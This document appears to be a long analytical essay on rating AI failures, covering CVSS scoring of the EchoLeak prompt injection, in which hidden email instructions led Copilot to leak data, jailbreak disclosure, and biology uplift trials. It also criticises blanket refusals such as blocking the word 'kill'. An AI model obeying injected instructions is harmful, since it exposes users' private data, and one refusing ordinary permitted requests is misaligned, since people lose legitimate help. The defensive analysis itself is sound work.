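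Alarm can also make a failure look worse than it is. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) relays an account of the dispute from Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. The researchers had asked the model to fix insecure code and then, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris and Willison consider this ordinary defensive work, but officials heard about a "jailbreak" of a model known for its skill at cyberattacks.

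Rating failures by reputational damage also rewards secrecy. A company can avoid embarrassment by fixing a failure or by hiding it, and hiding it is often easier. Anthropic's bounty program bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could help attackers, but they argue that agreements this broad protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers may also be tempted to grade reports low to protect their reputations.

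Fear of lawsuits makes this worse. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's record of a danger could help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the developer a reason not to acknowledge a report. Some researchers respond by publishing their jailbreaks on X, where attackers can read them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that independent experts hear appeals against a developer's grades, and that developers publish how often their leaders overrule those experts. Companies would then be embarrassed by playing down a serious report, rather than by receiving one.

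The fear of embarrassment also encourages blanket refusals, because an offensive answer can become a news story and a needless refusal usually annoys only one person. Willison's example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" processes on a server, the normal term for stopping them. A nervous AI developer has little to lose by blocking the word. Refusals make the news less often, though Gemini was ridiculed for refusing harmless requests as well as for its pictures.

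Microsoft's first remedy for Sydney was also crude. It limited every user to five turns per chat, although only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and it programmed Bing to end a conversation when users asked about its feelings. Many users asked for longer chats back, and by the following Tuesday Microsoft was raising the limit to six turns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. It eventually allowed 30. The five-turn limit was probably a reasonable temporary precaution for a preview product, but it would have been a poor permanent solution.

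### Rating the four test cases by embarrassment

The table separates how embarrassing each failure is now from how embarrassing it would be if a major newspaper reported it accurately.

| Invented case | Embarrassment now | If a newspaper reported it | Direct harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rude airline chatbot | High | High | None |
| B. Library-book chemistry | Moderate | Low | None |
| C. Email assistant leaks files | Low | Very high | Loss of private files |
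| D. Virology technique, one team | Very low | Very high | None |

The order nearly reverses when everyone knows the facts. Case B becomes less embarrassing because an accurate article would mention the library book. Cases C and D become much more embarrassing, even though the failures haven't changed. A company that rated failures only by present embarrassment would address the rude chatbot first, and would have a strong incentive to keep the email leak and the virology technique quiet.

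The newspaper test is a better guide, since it at least removes the reward for secrecy. But a rater still can't use it to decide whether case C or case D is worse. Case C has already harmed someone, while case D could harm far more people if the technique spread. To compare them, the rater needs an estimate of the harm.

Case A deserves a quick check before the developer dismisses it as trivial. The airline should find out whether its chatbot also invents fares or refund rules when honest customers ask ordinary questions. A customer who jailbroke the chatbot into promising a free flight would struggle to show that he had reasonably relied on the promise. But Moffatt won partly because the tribunal found it reasonable to trust the chatbot's answer, and an airline whose chatbot misled customers in the same way could owe money to many of them.

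## The case for rating by exploitability

Developers can estimate how much harm a failure could do by asking what an attacker could use it for in a deployed system. Security engineers usually judge software flaws this way. For an AI product, the answer depends largely on things outside the model: the data it can read, the tools it can use and the permissions its owner has given it.

The same flaw can be trivial in one product and serious in another. Suppose hidden instructions take control of a model one time in five, in every product that uses it. The table shows what an attacker would gain in four hypothetical products.

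| Product | What the model can reach | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Text the user pastes in | A few strange answers |
| Email assistant that only reads | The inbox | Misleading summaries |
| Email assistant that can also send | The inbox and the outside world | The owner's private mail |
| Software agent with administrator rights | A company's live servers | Control of the company's service |

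Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a security newsletter article, draws the same contrast for jailbreaks. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that can act on live infrastructure, even if the technique is identical.

Exploitability is also easier to test than uplift, which may require a trial with thousands of people. An engineer can set up a copy of the email assistant, send it the hostile message and check whether any mail leaves. If the attack works one time in five, 11 attempts give a better than 90% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

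The test often suggests a remedy too. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data out. A thief needs all three, so a developer can stop the theft by removing any one of them, without fixing the model. The model will still follow strangers' instructions, but the strangers will gain much less from it.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

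CVSS is the best-known attempt to put a number on this kind of judgement. It first appeared in 2004, and FIRST released version 4 in 2023. Many published scores, including those for the AI flaw discussed below, still use version 3.1.

A rater starts with eight base metrics, which describe features of the flaw that should stay the same over time and wherever the software runs.

| Base metric | Question for the rater | Possible values and their weights |
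|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.22 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62 or 0.68, high 0.27 or 0.50 |
| User interaction | Must someone else do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
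| Scope | Does the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data leaks? | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much data can the attacker alter? | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |
| Availability | How badly does the service suffer? | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

The first four metrics measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure the damage. Scope determines which version of the formula the rater uses. If the attacker needs some privileges, the weight for that metric is also higher when the scope has changed.

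Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, raters must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the system's usual defences, and they must score the reasonable worst case. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) adds that they should count only what the attacker gains beyond the access he already had. This is similar to uplift, but the baseline is his earlier access to the system, not the other tools he could have used.

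The rater then puts the weights into a formula. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), it begins with two sums:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

If the scope is unchanged:

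impact = 6.42 × combined loss

score = impact + exploitability

If the scope has changed:

impact = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The rater caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0, however easy the attack is.

Because the exploitability weights multiply, one serious obstacle for the attacker lowers the whole product. Each extra kind of damage adds less to the combined loss than the one before. One high loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. The term raised to the fifteenth power is close to zero unless the losses are near their maximum.

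Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on its user's work email and files. An attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot followed them and leaked sensitive data. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), the victim did not have to click on anything, and Microsoft released a fix in May 2025. Microsoft made the flaw public on June 11 under the number CVE-2025-32711. (A CVE number is a public serial number for a software flaw.)

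GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes Microsoft's published vector, a shorthand for the company's eight answers. It begins AV:N/AC:L, which means the attack vector is "network" and the attack complexity is low. The attack needs no privileges and no action by anyone else. The scope is changed, the loss of confidentiality is high, the loss of integrity is low, and the service stays up.

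The exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, the highest value possible. The combined loss is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1), or 0.657. The impact is 7.52 × 0.628, minus 0.004, or 4.72. Adding the two parts and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3, a critical score.

The NVD scored the same flaw at 7.5.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
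| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Exploitability part | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact part | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Microsoft and the NVD agreed on how easy the attack was. Most of the gap between their scores comes from scope. Changing only the scope value in the NVD's vector raises its score from 7.5 to 8.6, and also recording a low loss of integrity raises it to 9.3.

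Scope is hard to judge here because it depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox it reads belong to the same security system. The attacker crosses a boundary if Copilot is a separate program that should have kept strangers away from the mail, but not if it is part of the user's account. Both readings are reasonable. The NVD's vector is the same one that FIRST uses for a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who requests it, so even the lower score indicates a serious flaw.

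The base score is also meant only as a starting point. Raters can adjust it with temporal metrics, which cover things that change, such as whether a fix exists, and with environmental metrics, which cover one organisation's setup. In its full vector, Microsoft recorded that nobody had shown working attack code and that an official fix was available. Those two facts multiply the score by 0.91 and 0.95, lowering it from 9.3 to 8.1. The headline score is still 9.3, even though Microsoft fixed the flaw before announcing it.

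### What version 4 changed

CVSS version 4 removes the scope metric. Raters now score damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. For EchoLeak, a rater would have to state whether the secrets leaked from Copilot or from something beyond it. Raters could still disagree about that, but readers could see the disagreement in the scores.

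User interaction can now be none, passive or active. It is passive when the victim is only using the product normally, such as by asking an assistant to summarise the day's mail. According to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, version 4 also splits attack complexity into the defences an attacker must defeat and the conditions that must already hold in the target system. A table of scores based on expert comparisons replaces the formula above.

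FIRST also wants people to stop treating the base score as final. A score that uses only base metrics is now called CVSS-B. FIRST's version 4 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, replaces the temporal metrics with threat metrics and applies the worst case until someone supplies better information. New supplemental metrics let a rater record more facts about a flaw but don't affect its score.

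### The argument over CVSS

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the warning that CVSS measures severity, not risk, but many organisations still use it to measure risk. The payment card industry, for example, has required merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. That rule treats a flaw that criminals use every day the same as one that nobody has ever used.

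FIRST doesn't fully separate severity from likelihood either. It scores attacks over a network higher than attacks that require touching the machine, because it assumes more people could carry out a network attack. The number of people who could attack affects how likely an attack is, not how bad it would be, so the score includes a rough guess about likelihood.

In the best-known critique, *Towards Improving CVSS* (December 2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that companies wrongly use the base score directly as a risk rating. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) quotes their further objection that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". The values in the table above are really ranks. A high loss is worse than a low one, but that doesn't explain why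 it should count as 0.56 and not 0.40, or why the rater should multiply some weights and add others.

Art Manion, one of the critics, told his audience in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that he had worked on CVSS himself. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he later argued for replacing it.

In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list thread about the critique, Bruce (2019) of Intel's product security team replied that people who use the score in isolation are managing their security flaws badly. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about misuse, but it doesn't address the complaint about the formula, which would apply even if everyone used the score as FIRST intends.

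The formula has produced at least one unwanted result. In version 3.0, raising the confidentiality loss of a certain flaw from low to high lowered its environmental score from 5.6 to 5.5. FIRST fixed this in version 3.1 by adjusting two numbers, chosen partly to change as few existing scores as possible. Keeping scores stable was sensible for people who already relied on them, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the numbers are right.

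NIST (2022) later tested whether the version 3 formula reflects the opinions of the experts who maintain it, and found that it does, fairly closely. This is some defence of the formula, but it doesn't show that a flaw scored 9 tends to do more damage than one scored 7.

### How far raters disagree

A severity score is most useful when two people who rate the same flaw get about the same answer. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score common types of flaw with version 3.1. The participants disagreed most about attack vector, user interaction and scope. Scope is also the main reason Microsoft and the NVD gave EchoLeak different scores.

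Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating. Individual ratings were more consistent than this suggests, because each person rated about four flaws. If each rating had a 25% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 68% of people would change at least one. Even a 25% chance is high for a score that decides what engineers fix first.

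More experienced raters were not clearly better. Wunder and colleagues found that correct scoring depended more on the metrics than on a rater's experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of the participants had never read. A typical assessment took about five minutes. In the same survey, 85% called CVSS inconsistent but 80% still found it useful, perhaps because they prefer an unreliable common language to none.

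Earlier studies had similar results. Wunder and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. That study treated the NVD's score as correct, but the NVD's score is also somebody's judgement, as EchoLeak illustrates.

### Predicted and confirmed attacks

*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* reports no correlation between a flaw's CVSS score and whether attackers exploit it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduces risk no better than fixing them at random. A defender of CVSS can reply that a measure of severity need not predict attacks, but a company with 10,000 unpatched flaws and time to fix 500 needs to predict which ones attackers will exploit, and the base score is often the only number it has.

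Security engineers have developed two main ways to fill this gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 pieces of information about the flaw and about attacks that security companies have observed. According to Resilient Cyber, a company that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work that following CVSS would take. EPSS ignores how much harm a flaw could do to a particular company, so a likely attack on an unimportant machine can outrank a less likely one on a vital machine.

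The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Known exploitation is much stronger evidence than a prediction, but by then the flaw already has victims. Commercial researchers have also found exploited flaws that are missing from the list. CISA has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses decision trees called SSVC.

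EchoLeak fits neither method well. Three days after the flaw became public, CISA recorded no known exploitation. Its EPSS estimate was about 7% on November 16, 2026, according to GCVE, higher than for 94% of scored flaws. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft had fixed the flaw there 18 months earlier, so there should be no unpatched copies to attack. The estimate makes more sense as a sign of how much attention the flaw has attracted than as a forecast.

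Neither method works for most model failures. EPSS and CISA's list both depend on CVE numbers, and a jailbreak of a chatbot rarely gets one. A jailbreak also doesn't leave the kind of trace that security companies look for on their customers' networks. Only the developer can search its logs for jailbreaks.

### Scoring attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scores work for attacks on language models. They scored each of 56 published attacks, in seven groups of eight, with CVSS and three other systems. Two groups were jailbreaks, one was prompt injections, and the rest included attacks that poison a model's training or extract its data.

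Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, did the scoring. The researchers averaged their answers and questioned any that seemed mistaken. To check the method, they had the models score nine ordinary software flaws that human experts had already scored. The models matched the official CVSS vector exactly for seven of the nine. But those scores had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, so the check is weak evidence of how well they rate a new attack.

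Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that the scores varied too little to rank the attacks. The clearest example was attack vector, where 55 of the 56 attacks got the same value, "network", because people reach most language models over the internet. Only attack complexity varied much within the groups. They concluded that researchers need new measures designed for language models.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Attacks may get similar scores because they are similar, and averaging three raters' answers tends to remove differences. The results also contain some errors. Recalculating the scores from all 56 printed vectors with the official formula changes four of them, all for jailbreaks.

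| Jailbreak technique | Printed score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| SCAV | 7.1 (high) | 7.5 (high) |
| Simple Adaptive Attack | 7.2 (high) | 5.8 (medium) |
| PAL | 7.2 (high) | 5.8 (medium) |
| GCQ | 5.4 (medium) | 3.7 (low) |

For GCQ, the exploitability part is 2.22 and the impact part is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. They add up to 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7. The first error, in SCAV's score, is visible without any calculation, because the three techniques listed just before it have the same vector and a printed score of 7.5. The printed formula for an unchanged scope also contains a stray 1.08, but this doesn't explain any of the four errors.

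The errors don't overturn the main finding, because Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured variation in the individual metrics, not in the final scores. If anything, the corrected scores vary more. Scores for the group of jailbreaks that includes GCQ now range from 3.7 to 8.2, instead of 5.4 to 8.2.

A deeper problem is that they scored techniques rather than flaws in products. One of the eight prompt injections, the general method of hiding instructions in material a model will read, scored 5.9. EchoLeak used that method against a real product and scored 7.5 or 9.3. Anyone scoring a technique by itself has to guess what the model can reach, which the security engineer thinks matters most.

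The OWASP Risk Rating, another of the tested systems, includes damage to reputation among its 15 factors. The AI raters scored all 56 attacks between 6 and 9 out of 10 on this factor, which suggests that embarrassment is no easier to score than exploitability.

### What CVSS leaves out

CVSS works best when the victim is the owner of the flawed system. It counts only leaked data, altered data and lost service. Suppose a jailbroken chatbot helps a criminal write a convincing scam. The chatbot's own data has not been leaked or altered and it is still running, so a strict rater would enter "none" for all three and the score would be 0. FIRST states that threats to life, financial losses and public sentiment are outside the scope of CVSS, and suggests that organisations consider them separately. The score therefore excludes, by design, embarrassment and much of the harm that uplift is meant to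 measure.

When an attack crashes a web server, FIRST treats the effect on the people who rely on it as secondary, because "users are not considered components". This was already a problem for medical devices. Wunder and colleagues note that Spring and colleagues criticised CVSS in 2021 for ignoring consequences for human life. CVSS version 4 partly addresses this by letting an organisation record that an attack on its system could injure someone. That would cover a hacked insulin pump, but it fits poorly when a chatbot works normally and the injury happens months later, after a stranger has acted on its advice.

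CVSS also doesn't account well for chance. A conventional attack on a software flaw usually works every time once the attacker has the right conditions, but the same prompt may get a forbidden answer from a language model on one attempt and a refusal on the next. CVSS defines attack complexity as low if the attacker can expect "repeatable success" and high if success depends on things outside his control, and the rater has to choose one. For EchoLeak, changing only that rating from low to high would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5.

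A success rate would be more informative if the rater also knew how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts are independent, an injection that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 emails. A 10% rate is nearly as good as 100% for someone who can email a whole company, but it is much less useful to a jailbreaker whose account the developer will close after three suspicious requests.

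Finally, CVSS treats a flaw as a specific mistake that a vendor can correct. Microsoft could block the route that EchoLeak used, but the weakness behind all prompt injections remains, so someone may find another route. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If the weakness can't be removed, the "official fix" in Microsoft's vector means only that one attack has stopped working.

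Some of these gaps shrink if the rater scores each product separately. FIRST allows several base scores for a flaw that affects several products or platforms, so a model's weakness could score 0 in a chat window and 9.3 in an email assistant. However, the model's developer often doesn't know what its customers have connected to it. The businesses that deploy the model do know, and the environmental metrics are meant for them. But Resilient Cyber expects few of them to use those metrics, since most organisations never got beyond base scores for ordinary software.

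### OWASP's AI scoring project

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is working on a replacement called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score and has an online calculator. It covers jailbreaks and other problems, such as poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. It focuses first on OWASP's list of the main security risks of AI agents, the systems where permissions matter most.

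AIVSS was still a draft in the summer of 2026, at version 0.8. Its founding members include people from NIST, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Resilient Cyber article argues that OWASP would be a more credible home for a jailbreak scale than the companies whose models it would rate. Its writer is also a founding member of AIVSS, so he has an interest in the answer. The argument is still sound, because a company that helps write the scale has an obvious reason to prefer one that makes its own failures look mild.

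Including more facts about AI systems won't by itself make the scores reliable. Each new metric gives raters something else to disagree about, and they already disagree about simple ones, such as whether a user has to do anything. OWASP could easily check how well raters agree by giving the same 20 failures to 50 of them before it releases version 1.0.

### Rating the four test cases by exploitability

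The table gives two CVSS 3.1 scores for each invented case, the lower from a strict reading of the metrics and the higher from a generous but defensible one. The last column gives the broader judgement of the security engineer, who also considers whether anyone hostile can use the failure now.

| Invented case | Lower score | Higher score | Rating by exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rude airline chatbot | 0 | 5.3 | Low |
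| B. Library-book chemistry | 0 | 5.3 | Low |
| C. Email assistant leaks files | 6.5 | 9.3 | High |
| D. Virology technique, one team | 0 | 7.5 | Very low for now |

Case C is very close to EchoLeak. Its higher score uses Microsoft's answers, while its lower score uses the NVD's and also counts the victim's request for a summary as user interaction. Even the lower score is well above zero, and an engineer could confirm the flaw in an afternoon.

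In cases A and B, nobody steals or alters anything and the service keeps running, so a strict rater gives both a 0 ("no severity"). A more generous rater could count the chatbot's unwanted answers, such as swearing at a customer, as altered data. That would be a small loss of integrity and would raise each score to 5.3 ("medium").

CVSS does worst on Case D. On the strict reading, a technique that could help someone start an epidemic scores 0, the same as a rude chatbot, because the people at risk are not part of the system. The higher score comes from assuming a high loss of integrity, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan's AI raters did for 11 of their 16 jailbreaks. That score is more sensible, but the reason for it is poor, because altered data isn't what makes the technique dangerous.

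Case D ranks last under the broader judgement because only one research team has the technique. The CVSS base score does not reflect this, since raters must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw.

Case A's rating depends most on what the airline does next. If the airline lets the chatbot issue refunds, a customer could give himself one with the same jailbreak that made the chatbot swear. The failure would then rank near the top of the airline's list, even though the model hadn't changed.

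## What uplift trials have found

To estimate uplift, or how much a model helps people, researchers run trials in which some people have a model, others have only the internet, and everyone attempts the same task. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models completed a series of tasks no more often than novices without them. Two studies of biology work done at a computer found large gains, while a trial of cyberattacks found little clear benefit. The results differ partly because the tasks differ, and several of the trials used models that are now well out of date.

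### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign each person to a group. The control group can use search engines, videos and other websites but no AI, while the model group can use the same resources plus one or more models. Without random assignment, the most technically skilled people might choose the model, and the researchers could mistake their skill for the model's help.

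Graders should be blinded, meaning they don't know which participants had the model, because a grader who expects the model group to do better may score its work more generously. Participants can't be blinded, because they know whether they are using a model. Careful researchers also register their main measure in advance, so that they can't try 20 measures and report whichever looks best.

Luck can still make two groups differ. By convention, a difference is called statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Researchers also give a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists. Small trials have low power, so they often miss real effects.

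Trials report results as either risk ratios or odds ratios, which are easy to confuse. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the risk ratio is 80 divided by 50, or 1.6. The odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the odds ratio is 4. The two figures are close when success is rare, but the odds ratio makes the effect look much larger when success is common.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on 15 teams that planned biological attacks with or without a model from summer 2023. The plans were of similar quality with and without the model. OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4 the same year, using 50 biology experts and 50 students, and found small improvements that were not statistically significant.

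### Active Site's laboratory trial

Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, so Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial with novices in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

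The participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three were the core of the trial because together they approximate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a safe stand-in virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants got goals but no instructions for reaching them.

All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups. The 77 people in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The 76 people in the control group had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Two couriers collected everyone's samples and mixed them, so the staff who tested them did not know which group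 each sample came from.

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Results on individual tasks were a little better for the model group.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
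|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner.

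The researchers then divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the model group than in the control group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be. Someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five, so a few capable people can raise the figures for many steps at once.

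Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that the effect is positive at about 85%. (The interval for the main measure has the same upper limit, apparently by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand. Still, a modest benefit is probably a better summary of the evidence than no benefit.

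Most experts had expected much higher completion rates. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about one in a million. The trial is very strong evidence that the tasks were harder for novices than the forecasters thought, even with AI. It is much weaker evidence about how much the models helped, because the forecasts imply that a model makes success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is inside the trial's interval.

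### Why the trial could not rule out a doubling

With five completions in the internet group, the model group needed 13, about two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be significant on the statistical test that Hong and colleagues used. Ten completions, twice as many as the internet group had, would still not have been a significant difference.

When so few people finish, one person's luck also has a large effect on the result. Two more completions in the model group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, and the headline result would have been that AI helped slightly.

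Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. So if the models had roughly doubled the novices' chance of success, the trial would probably have missed it.

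A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers could instead choose easier tasks or give people more time, so that more of them finish. But easier tasks are less like the work of building a weapon, and longer trials further delay results about models that are already becoming outdated.

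The trial ruled out very large effects. If the models had made novices ten times as likely to succeed, dozens of people in the model group would have finished. This was reassuring for companies that had feared such an effect from a mid-2025 model, but of little use to those whose threshold was a doubling of the success rate.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text, or because the models gave bad advice. The difference matters to developers because a better model can fix bad advice fairly quickly but may do much less to make up for a lack of practical skill.

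The published results at first favoured the first explanation. In the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues recorded correct requests from 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to happen during the laboratory work.

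*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis in which RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had asked the models for several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
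|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination of materials | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people could have succeeded in their last attempt, because the others had made the wrong choice. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41%, rather than the 21% found by counting all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit, since those who made the wrong choice might also have failed at the laboratory work. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants.

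If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the model group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who completed it. This calculation is optimistic, but it suggests that better advice alone might have made the models' worst task one of their best.

Bad advice from the models explains part of the result, as they often recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so a lack of practical skill was an obstacle too.

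The participants' behaviour and opinions fit a mixture of the two explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

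### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, shows how much researchers can learn by watching people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day task. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

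Three of the five people with the model completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four people with the model and three without it had succeeded after a second attempt. But they also write that only one more person without the model succeeded the second time, which would make two, not three. With five people in each group, one miscounted person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

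The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the difference between the groups harder to interpret. They do not treat the pilot as a measurement of uplift. They mainly conclude that people vary too much for small trials like this to rely on significance tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where and how a model helps.

The observations were useful because they revealed two faults that a success rate would not have shown. In early practice runs, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and interpret video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model avoided that problem, but some people felt its long answers slowed the work down. The reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks is another reason to keep detailed records. But a developer comparing two failures needs to know the size of the effect as well as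 its cause, and measuring that size requires a larger trial.

### Larger gains at the computer

The same month Active Site published its result, researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, reported nearly the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading models.

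Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or to about three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and even the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

| Problem set | Mean score without models (out of 100) | Mean score with models (out of 100) |
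|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 |

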